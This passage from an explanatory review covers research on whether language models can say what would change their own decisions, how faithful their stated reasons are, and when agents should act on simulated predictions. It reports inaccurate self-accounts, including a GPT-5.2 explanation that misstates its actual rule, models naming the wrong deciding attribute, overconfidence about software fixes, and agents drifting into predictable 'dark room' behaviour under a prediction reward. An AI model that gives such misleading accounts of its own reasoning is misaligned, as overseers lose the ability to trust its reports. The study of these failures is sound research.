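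Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B are much smaller than current leading models, and refusing a request is simpler than most of what an agent does. Pres and colleagues also expect the method to miss rare behaviours, because it can only reward descriptions that match behaviour seen during training.

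## Can a model say what would have changed its decision?

Models can usually name a change that would have led them to decide differently, but they are poor at finding the smallest one. In a 2025 study, researchers asked seven models for the smallest such change, and most of the models' suggestions would not have changed the decision. Newer models' explanations help an observer predict what the models will decide in similar cases, though some of the explanations are badly misleading. These findings don't show that the models' decisions are bad.

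### Valid and minimal edits

In a self-generated counterfactual explanation, a model makes a decision, then edits the input so that it would have decided otherwise. Researchers check the explanation by giving the edited input to a fresh copy of the model with no record of the first decision. The edit is valid if the fresh copy makes the intended new decision, and minimal if no smaller edit would have produced it.

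Suppose a model judges from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000 a year, and it says yes to anyone with at least a bachelor's degree. It says no to a 30-year-old with a high-school diploma. What would have changed its answer?

| Edit | New answer | Size of edit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | Yes | 0.11 | 0 |
| Doctorate, and age 50 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.19 |
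| Associate's degree (two years of college) | No | 0.09 | – |

The size of an edit is the average change across the features, with each change measured as a share of that feature's full range. If education has 24 levels, its range is 23 steps. An edit that moves education up five steps, from a diploma to a bachelor's degree, and leaves age unchanged has a size of (5/23 + 0)/2 = 0.11.

The first edit is valid and minimal. The second is valid but changes much more than necessary, so it doesn't show whether age mattered or how much education was enough. The third is invalid and would mislead anyone who relied on it.

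### Large edits that work and small ones that don't

It is easy to test whether an edit is valid, but finding the smallest valid edit means searching every possible input. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made this possible with three simple tasks:

- judging whether a person earns more than $50,000, from age and education (1,920 cases);
- judging whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 cases);
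- judging whether a patient has heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 cases).

The researchers recorded each model's decision on cases covering every combination of values, so they could look up exactly where it changed. They then asked the model to edit each case, either with no further instructions or with a request for the smallest edit that would change its decision. The table gives the percentage of valid edits without and with that request.

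| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 99 → 50 | 100 → 15 | 100 → 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 → 15 | 100 → 10 | 100 → 25 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 89 → 11 | 92 → 13 | 94 → 34 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 93 → 10 | 78 → 21 | 91 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 → 67 | 100 → 18 | 100 → 23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99 → 52 | 100 → 19 | 100 → 19 |
| o3 | 100 → 50 | 100 → 40 | 100 → 32 |

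When models weren't asked for the smallest edit, nearly all their edits changed the decision, but the edits were much larger than necessary. On average, o3's edits exceeded the smallest valid edit by 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease, where 1 is the distance between the two most different cases. When o3 had to make a house cost more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house the task allowed 46% of the time. A reader can learn almost nothing from that edit about which features affected the original decision. On average, models found the smallest valid edit in only 2.9% of cases.

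When the researchers asked models for the smallest edit that would change their decision, most edits no longer changed it. The valid edits, meaning those that did change it, were close to minimal, with an average excess of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3. Models found the smallest valid edit in 14.9% of cases on average, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

If a model had a rough but unbiased idea of where its decision changes and aimed just past that point, it would cross it about half the time. Gemma, GPT-4.1 and o3 were near this level on income. Most of the other scores were far lower, so the models generally expected their decisions to change sooner than they did. The percentages don't show how far off the invalid edits were, because a near miss counts the same as a large one.

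### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning models had no clear advantage. Although o3 did best on house prices, the two R1 models did worst on income. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of R1-Distill-Llama-70B's reasoning traces on house prices and found that the model never explicitly tried to predict its own decision. It considered what makes houses expensive, as if someone else were setting the price.

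The researchers then gave this model a six-step plan. It had to propose an edit, predict what it would decide about the edited house, and check whether that differed from its original decision. If so, it had to try a smaller edit, and if not, a larger one. After considering at least five edits, it had to choose the smallest that would work. The share of valid edits on house prices rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the average excess rose slightly, from 0.025 to 0.033.

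In one example of its reasoning, the model had judged that a house of 10,000 square feet with five bedrooms cost more than $1.5 million. It calculated that the smallest possible edit was to remove 500 square feet, then predicted that this would bring the price below $1.5 million. Its only reason for this prediction was that area has a large effect on price, which doesn't show that the decision changes at 9,500 square feet.

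Unstable decisions with no clear turning point don't fully explain the results, and neither does an inability to measure the size of an edit. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its invalid edits failed under every wording. In a separate test of measuring distance, o3 always picked the closest of four houses to a given one, and the R1 models did so at least 98% of the time. The other four models did so only 58% to 72% of the time, so poor arithmetic may have contributed to their errors.

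All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have come out since. The tasks were also far simpler than most decisions an agent makes, though this should have made the smallest edit easier to find.

### Why the test needs a fresh copy

*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) found that when models edit a question to change their own answer, they often don't give the intended answer to the edited version. In one example, Ken puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, then doubles the total with gummy worms. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered that the box weighs 16 pounds. Asked to change the problem so that its answer would be 25, it raised the first amount to 3 pounds. The correct answer to the new problem is (3 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 22, and the model answered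 26 when given the problem in a new conversation. Raising the first amount to 3.5 pounds would have made the correct answer 25.

The study tested seven open models with up to 70 billion parameters on six sets of questions. The researchers checked each edit twice, once with a fresh copy of the model and once in the same conversation, where the model could still see its first answer and the request to change it. The table gives the percentage of valid edits for the four larger models on four of the sets, with the fresh copy's result first.

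| Model | Mathematics | Income | Yes-or-no decisions about people | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 / 61 | 67 / 99 | 90 / 77 | 94 / 86 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 / 86 | 53 / 99 | 84 / 90 | 98 / 99 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6 / 85 | 100 / 100 | 84 / 67 | 99 / 99 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 3 / 54 | 34 / 50 | 84 / 66 | 92 / 54 |

On mathematics, Mistral Small gave the intended answer 86% of the time in the same conversation, but a fresh copy without that conversation never did. In the same conversation, the model had been told which answer the new problem should have, so it could repeat that answer without solving the problem. The earlier conversation can also make the intended answer less likely, as it did for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on film reviews. Testing in the same conversation therefore doesn't show what the model would have decided if it had received the edited input from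 the start.

The low scores on mathematics are weak evidence about self-knowledge, because writing a problem whose answer is exactly 25 takes mathematical skill that a model may lack even if it knows itself well. The income results are more relevant, since the model only has to change its own judgement.

### Do newer models explain themselves better?

Larger models are better at producing edits that change their decisions, but it is unclear whether the strongest models of 2026 can find the smallest such edits. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. The smallest models' edits changed their decisions 4% to 51% of the time, depending on the model family and task, compared with 87% to 94% for the largest models. But these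 models are no newer than those in the 2025 studies, and the paper measured only how close each edit was to the original text, not whether a smaller edit would have worked.

Asking models to list the words behind a decision before editing them usually made the edits smaller and increased their overlap with the words people considered important, but the edits didn't consistently change the decision more often. An explanation can therefore look better to a reader without describing the model any more accurately.

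Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on an easier kind of explanation. Each model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it in ordinary language. Other models then predicted what it would decide about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

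gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%. This is compatible with the 2025 results, because an explanation can show that age mattered without giving the exact age at which the decision would change.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on which model gave them, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it followed the principle of not taking active measures. A reader who believed this explanation would have expected it to go straight again when the researchers swapped the men and women, but it swerved into the men.

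A model's own explanations were also slightly more useful than those of other models that had made the same decision, with gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. The researchers attribute this to self-knowledge, but as with self-prediction, an advantage over other models doesn't by itself prove introspection.

### Asking an agent why it acted

An agent's explanation of what would have changed its decision is best treated as a hypothesis to test. Suppose an agent rolls back a website's software and says it would have waited if fewer than 2% of requests had been failing. Its operator can give a fresh copy of the agent the same record, with the failure rate changed to 1.9%, and see whether it still rolls back the software.

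The record has to stop just before the decision, so that the fresh copy can't see the rollback or the explanation, but it should include everything the agent had read by then. The edit has to be consistent with the rest of the record. For example, changing only the percentage creates a contradiction if the record also contains a long list of failed requests. The operator also has to block the copy's commands from reaching the real website, and run the test several times if the agent's choices vary.

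In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of investigation. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled it. In another case, a model invented a file name for a tool to use because it was instructed to write "NO other text". Without that rule, it pointed out that the file name was missing.

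An investigation like this costs about $1 to $2 and, where a suitable edit is possible, gives more direct evidence than the agent's own account. The researchers also trained two Qwen models to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour, and the models improved even on new kinds of cases. But a separate comparison, similar to the one by Binder and colleagues, found no sign that models have privileged access to information about themselves. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a related method that rewards a model for mentioning exactly the factors that would change its decision.

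Even a valid explanation can mislead people. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that when people are told a decision would change at a certain point, they tend to assume it stays changed beyond that point. If the agent would wait at a failure rate of 1.9%, an operator might assume it would also wait at 1%. That seems likely, but one test at 1.9% doesn't establish it.

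### Good decisions with poor explanations

The accuracy of a model's explanation is separate from the quality of its decision. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues compared each edit only with the model's own decisions, so whether the model was right about anyone's income did not affect the result. A model could get every income right and still fail to identify which change would have altered its answer.

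*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) found that models can choose systematically while giving inaccurate reasons. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B chose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety and two other attributes. The researchers used each model's past choices to estimate how much weight it gave each attribute. These weights correctly predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the attribute a model named as most important was the one with the most estimated influence only 61.0% of the time.

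Some of these mismatches were close calls between two attributes. But in 314 cases where the model named a different attribute from the one with the most estimated influence, removing the most influential attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the named one changed it 36.0% of the time. The models' choices were also more orderly than their explanations suggested, in that they were almost never based on an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging.

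An accurate explanation doesn't make a decision good. If a model approved loans only for people whose names began with A, its decisions would be absurd even though it could state exactly what would have changed them.

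## When should an agent act on a simulated outcome?

An agent should act on a simulated outcome if the errors it probably contains wouldn't change the choice, or if checking would be worse than making a wrong choice. A simulator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether its errors will change the choice. In a September 2026 study, two simulators of the same simple game had almost the same total error, but a planner succeeded 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other.

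### Errors that change the choice

Suppose an agent predicts that one action is worth 8 and another is worth 5. Even if both numbers are wrong, the agent picks the better action unless it overrated the first by at least 3 more than it overrated the second. An error about something that affects neither value doesn't change the choice.

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this idea using a small grid game and no language model. A character has to pick up a key, open the only door in a wall and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state of the game, and six of them matter for the task: the positions of the character and the key, whether the character has the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe things like a colour and two distracting objects.

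The researchers made 48 simulators by adding random errors to the game's true rules. The errors affected the relevant numbers, the irrelevant ones, or both. They also trained seven simulators on records of play. A planning program used each simulator to look a few moves ahead, made the first move of the best sequence, and planned again from the real result.

| Simulator | Total error | Planner's success |
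|---|---|---|
| True rules | 0.020 | 97% |
| Errors only in irrelevant numbers | 0.151 | 97% |
| Errors in relevant numbers too | 0.152 | 37% |

Across all 55 simulators, total error correlated with success at only −0.25, compared with −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers. The experiment's design explains part of this difference, because the planner never read the irrelevant numbers.

Errors in the relevant numbers did no harm until they were large enough to put the character in the wrong square, and they did more harm when the planner looked further ahead. Which numbers were relevant depended on the task. When the researchers changed the game so that the colour determined which of two goals was safe, the success rate with a simulator that often got the colour wrong fell from 97% to 82%.

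For the seven trained simulators, neither measure reliably predicted success. One had learned from random play, in which the character rarely picked up the key, so it predicted that picking up the key wouldn't work. Its average errors were small, but the planner using it never succeeded. An agent therefore needs to be right about the particular event its plan depends on. In Chen and Chen's placebo-controlled study, that was usually whether an action could take effect. The agent may not know in advance which event matters. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate from data which numbers mattered, but the estimates were not good enough to be useful.

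### Predicting whether the agent will finish

Sometimes the deciding fact is what the agent itself will do. Suppose a project is worth 10 if the agent finishes it and −5 if it doesn't, while declining is worth 2. If the chance of finishing is p, accepting is worth

10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

Suppose an agent can accept or decline a task. Declining is worth 2, and accepting has an expected value of 15p − 5, where p is the chance that the agent finishes the task. The agent should therefore accept only if p is above 7/15, or about 47%. If it predicts a 0.9 chance of finishing, accepting looks worth 8.5. If the true chance is 0.35, accepting is worth only 0.25, and the agent should have declined.

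| Predicted chance | True chance | True value of accepting | Loss from accepting instead of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 4.00 | none |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.75 | 0.25 |

An error of 0.30 does no harm in the top row, because accepting is still right. In the bottom row, an error of only 0.05 leads to the wrong choice, but the loss is small because the two options are almost equally good. The most harmful errors are large ones that move the estimate across the threshold. An agent as overconfident as GPT-5.2-Codex was about its software fixes could easily make such an error.

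### Should an agent plan around its own failures?

The calculation assumes that an agent should treat its own later failure as a fact to plan around. Philosophers disagree about this. The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) popularized. Holly Smith devised the original case in 1978, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019).

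In Jackson and Pargetter's version, someone invites the professor to review a book. The best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. The worst is that he accepts and doesn't write it, and declining falls in between. He can write the review, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never write it. Should he accept?

- **Actualism** compares what would really happen after each choice. If he accepted, there would be no review, so he ought to decline.
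- **Possibilism** looks for the best series of actions he could perform. Accepting and then writing the review is the best series, so he ought to accept.

With the project's numbers, the professor should decline under actualism, because accepting would lead to −5 and declining to 2, but should accept under possibilism, because the professor could then get 10.

The main argument for actualism is that accepting the review would lead to the worst result, and the people who need it would rather Procrastinate declined. The main argument against actualism is that it lets people escape a duty by being unreliable. It excuses Procrastinate because he would put the work off, but a conscientious professor would have to accept.

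Actualism also seems to contradict itself. It implies that Procrastinate ought to decline, but also that he ought to accept and then write the review, since that is the best thing he could do. He can't do both. Jackson and Pargetter reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to. He ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted, so if he did accept and write it, he would have had no duty to decline.

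Possibilists consider only what an agent is able to do, so they don't recommend that an AI agent accept a project beyond its abilities. They disagree with actualists only about failures the agent could avoid, such as giving up early or skipping a test it knows how to run. Even then, both can agree on how likely the agent is to finish. Someone deciding whether to give it the project needs that forecast, whatever the agent ought to do.

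Predicting its own lapses can also help an agent avoid them. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) compares planners that give extra weight to immediate burdens. A naive planner assumes it will act optimally later, while a sophisticated one predicts it will still have the same bias.

Suppose a chore takes 3 units of effort today, 5 tomorrow or 9 the day after, which is the deadline, and the planner counts immediate effort double. Today, the chore feels like 6. A naive planner expects to do it tomorrow for 5, so it waits. Tomorrow the chore feels like 10, so it waits again and ends up spending 9. A sophisticated planner foresees the second delay, so it compares 6 now with 9 later and does the chore today. Knowing about the bias doesn't always help, though. If the deadline were tomorrow, both planners would wait and spend 5 instead of 3.

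### When is it worth checking?

An agent may be able to test a prediction before deciding whether to act on it. Suppose a test could show whether the agent would finish a project. The agent would accept the project after a good result, for a payoff of 10, and decline it after a bad one, for a payoff of 2. If the true chance of finishing is 0.35, the average payoff with testing is 0.35 × 10 + 0.65 × 2 = 4.8, compared with 0.25 for accepting without testing. The test is therefore worth 4.55 to an agent that would otherwise accept.

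An agent that believes its chance of success is 0.9 would value the test less. It expects 8.5 without the test and 9.2 with it, so the test is worth at most 0.7 to it. Overconfidence leads the agent to make the wrong choice and to undervalue the test that would correct it. A rule for when to trust a prediction therefore needs some evidence of how accurate past predictions have been.

### Showing only confident predictions

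WorldEvolver was the best of the four methods in the June 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues. They call its rule of hiding low-confidence predictions selective foresight. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent drafts an action.
2. A world model, which is the same language model with a different prompt, predicts the result. Its prompt includes up to five real results of similar actions and some rules based on its past mistakes.
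3. If the model's confidence is above a threshold, the agent sees the prediction. Otherwise it sees nothing.
4. The agent chooses again, and may keep its draft or change it.
5. The software executes the action and adds the real result to the memory. If the agent changed its action, the world model also predicts the result of the new one, so that it can learn from any mistake.

The confidence score comes from the probabilities the model gave to the n tokens, or pieces of text, in its prediction:

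confidence = exp((1/n) Σ log p(token))

A prediction's confidence is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Thresholds near 0.99999 worked well. A threshold this high may be necessary partly because a single word can decide whether an action worked. If a prediction has 40 tokens with probability 1 and one crucial token with probability 0.6, its confidence is still 0.988.

The confidence scores are much too high to treat as probabilities of being right. In ALFWorld, Gemma 4 26B's average confidence was 0.991, but its predictions scored only 0.765 on a measure of how well their words matched the real results. However, filtering only requires that better predictions receive higher confidence scores. In pairs of predictions, the more confident one was better 66% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% of the time in a science game, compared with 50% for guessing.

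The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed in at least one of five attempts. ReflAct is a variant of ReAct in which the agent first considers how its situation relates to its goal.

| Model and task | No predictions | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, ALFWorld, ReAct | 23.9 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| Gemma 4 26B, ALFWorld, ReflAct | 26.1 | 24.6 | 27.6 |
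| Gemma 4 26B, science game, ReAct | 44.4 | 46.7 | 52.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B, science game, ReflAct | 42.2 | 48.9 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, ALFWorld, ReAct | 49.3 | 43.3 | 50.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, ALFWorld, ReflAct | 50.0 | 44.8 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, science game, ReAct | 65.6 | 62.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, science game, ReflAct | 60.0 | 62.2 | 63.3 |

The filter helped in all eight settings, though any single difference could be due to chance. For GPT-5.4 mini, it mostly made up for harm caused by the predictions. Much stronger models are available now.

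Gemma changed its draft action in only 5% to 17% of the steps where it was given a confident prediction, so most of these predictions had no immediate effect, whether or not they were right.

The memory moderately increased prediction time, from 1.05 to 1.48 seconds per prediction for Gemma on one graphics processor. The filter needs access to token probabilities, which some companies don't provide for their models.

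### Replacing experiments with predictions

*MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence to decide when an agent can skip a real experiment. The agent writes programs that train machine-learning models, and a single program can take hours to run. MLE-World is a small Qwen model that reads a program and predicts its output, including any error message and the final score.

The researchers trained the model on about 497,000 past runs. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs, compared with 41.1% for the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had no such training.

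At each step, the agent considers four candidate programs and uses the predictions to choose or write one. A rule then decides whether to run it:

- If MLE-World predicts that the program will run out of time, don't run it.
- If it predicts the best score so far, always run the program.
- If it predicts any other success, run the program only if confidence is below 0.50.
- If it predicts any other failure, run the program only if confidence is below 0.56 or 0.83, depending on how the agent searches.

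When the agent doesn't run a program, it revises its work as if the predicted output were the actual result. Confidence here means the probability of the predicted type of outcome, such as a clean run or a particular error.

The thresholds reflect how long checking takes. A program that fails usually crashes within seconds, while a successful one takes much longer to run. Always running the program that looks best also protects against the optimizer's curse.

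The researchers tested five ways of searching on 17 tasks, with a limit of 12 hours per attempt. The table gives the agent's average percentile against human competitors and the hours it spent running programs.

| Search method | Percentile, always run | Percentile, with the rule | Hours, always run | Hours, with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No world model | 45.4 | – | 9.9 | – |
| Revise one program repeatedly | 51.3 | 55.4 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
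| Compare programs in pairs | 47.1 | 48.3 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Combine programs | 47.5 | 52.1 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Take the best predicted score | 50.2 | 52.9 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| Favour uncertain programs | 52.1 | 51.1 | 8.9 | 6.2 |

The rule cut running time by 30% to 40% without a clear loss of quality. The apparent gains in quality are less certain, since the largest gain after combining programs was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 6.4. In a separate test, the rule needed 19% less running time than skipping runs at random to reach a similar result, so confidence helped identify which runs to skip.

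These savings depend on past runs and on training MLE-World, which took 43 hours on eight powerful processors. All 17 tasks appeared in its training data, though the test programs didn't. On three unfamiliar tasks, its accuracy was 53.3%, still higher than DeepSeek's 42.1%.

A wrong prediction can do more damage in MLE-World than in WorldEvolver, where the agent always sees the real result of its action. If MLE-World confidently predicts an error that wouldn't occur, the agent may spend several steps fixing a program that already works. Both methods also rely on actions being safe to try. If an action can't be undone, such as deleting the only backup, low confidence is a reason to gather information or ask someone rather than run the action to find out what happens.

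### Does learning to predict make agents act better?

Another approach is to train agents to predict what they will observe, in the hope that they will choose better actions. Such training often raises success rates, but two audits found that much of the gain can remain even when agents are trained to predict wrong or meaningless answers.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict the next observation in ALFWorld. In the normal version, the model earned a reward for predictions similar to what really happened. In the mismatched version, the reward depended on similarity to real observations from other moments. In a third version, a coin flip determined the reward. The researchers then tested how well each model played when it could see a list of allowed actions.

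| Training | Tasks solved per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | Correct predictions | Steps spent in loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 56.2% | 45.8% | 24.7% |
| True observations | 37.3% | 83.9% | 57.0% | 3.3% |
| Mismatched observations | 34.6% | 83.2% | 27.3% | 2.1% |
| Coin flips | 30.4% | 87.2% | 52.8% | 1.9% |

Mismatched training kept 89% of the gain per attempt, even though it made the model much worse at predicting. Training with random coin-flip rewards kept 73%. All the trained models repeated themselves less and compared several actions more often before choosing, which may explain much of the improvement. It is less clear why random rewards would produce these changes.

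True observations helped a little when the model could choose from a list. But without the list, the model trained on true observations solved 9.0% of tasks per attempt, compared with 14.5% after mismatched training and 14.3% after coin flips. In the science game, true observations gave the best result per attempt, but no model solved more than 1.7% of tasks.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern with small Qwen3 models. While learning to play ALFWorld, the models also practised reproducing the next observation as text. In one comparison, the success rate was 68.6% with true observations and averaged 78.8% with placebos such as shuffled observations and random words. A control with the same amount of computation but no text to learn reached 48.6%. Wang concludes that the extra practice stabilizes training, whatever the text contains.

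Directly rewarding accurate predictions was worse. In ALFWorld, models eventually predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks, because they had settled into predictable behaviour. Wang calls this the dark room, after the puzzle of why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't stay in a dark room.

The prediction bonus lowered success because of how GRPO, a common training method, scores attempts. It subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts at the same task, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail but earn prediction bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Their scores become about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, so training strongly favours the best predictor. Making the bonuses ten times smaller gives the same scores. Removing the division brought success back to the level of training without the bonus.

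These audits used models with at most 8 billion parameters. They tested what models learn from predicting, but did not test whether an agent benefits from seeing a good prediction before it acts. MLE-World's predictions, for example, supply knowledge from past runs that the agent doesn't have.

Other training methods try to make the predictions more relevant to the agent's choices. *Model What Matters* (2026) trains agents to predict only the parts of an observation that are useful for later decisions. *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction* (2026) has the agent state what it is unsure about and builds the training targets from its answers. The paper reports that this consistently worked better than predicting the whole next observation. Training on mismatched versions of those targets would show how much of the improvement comes from their content.
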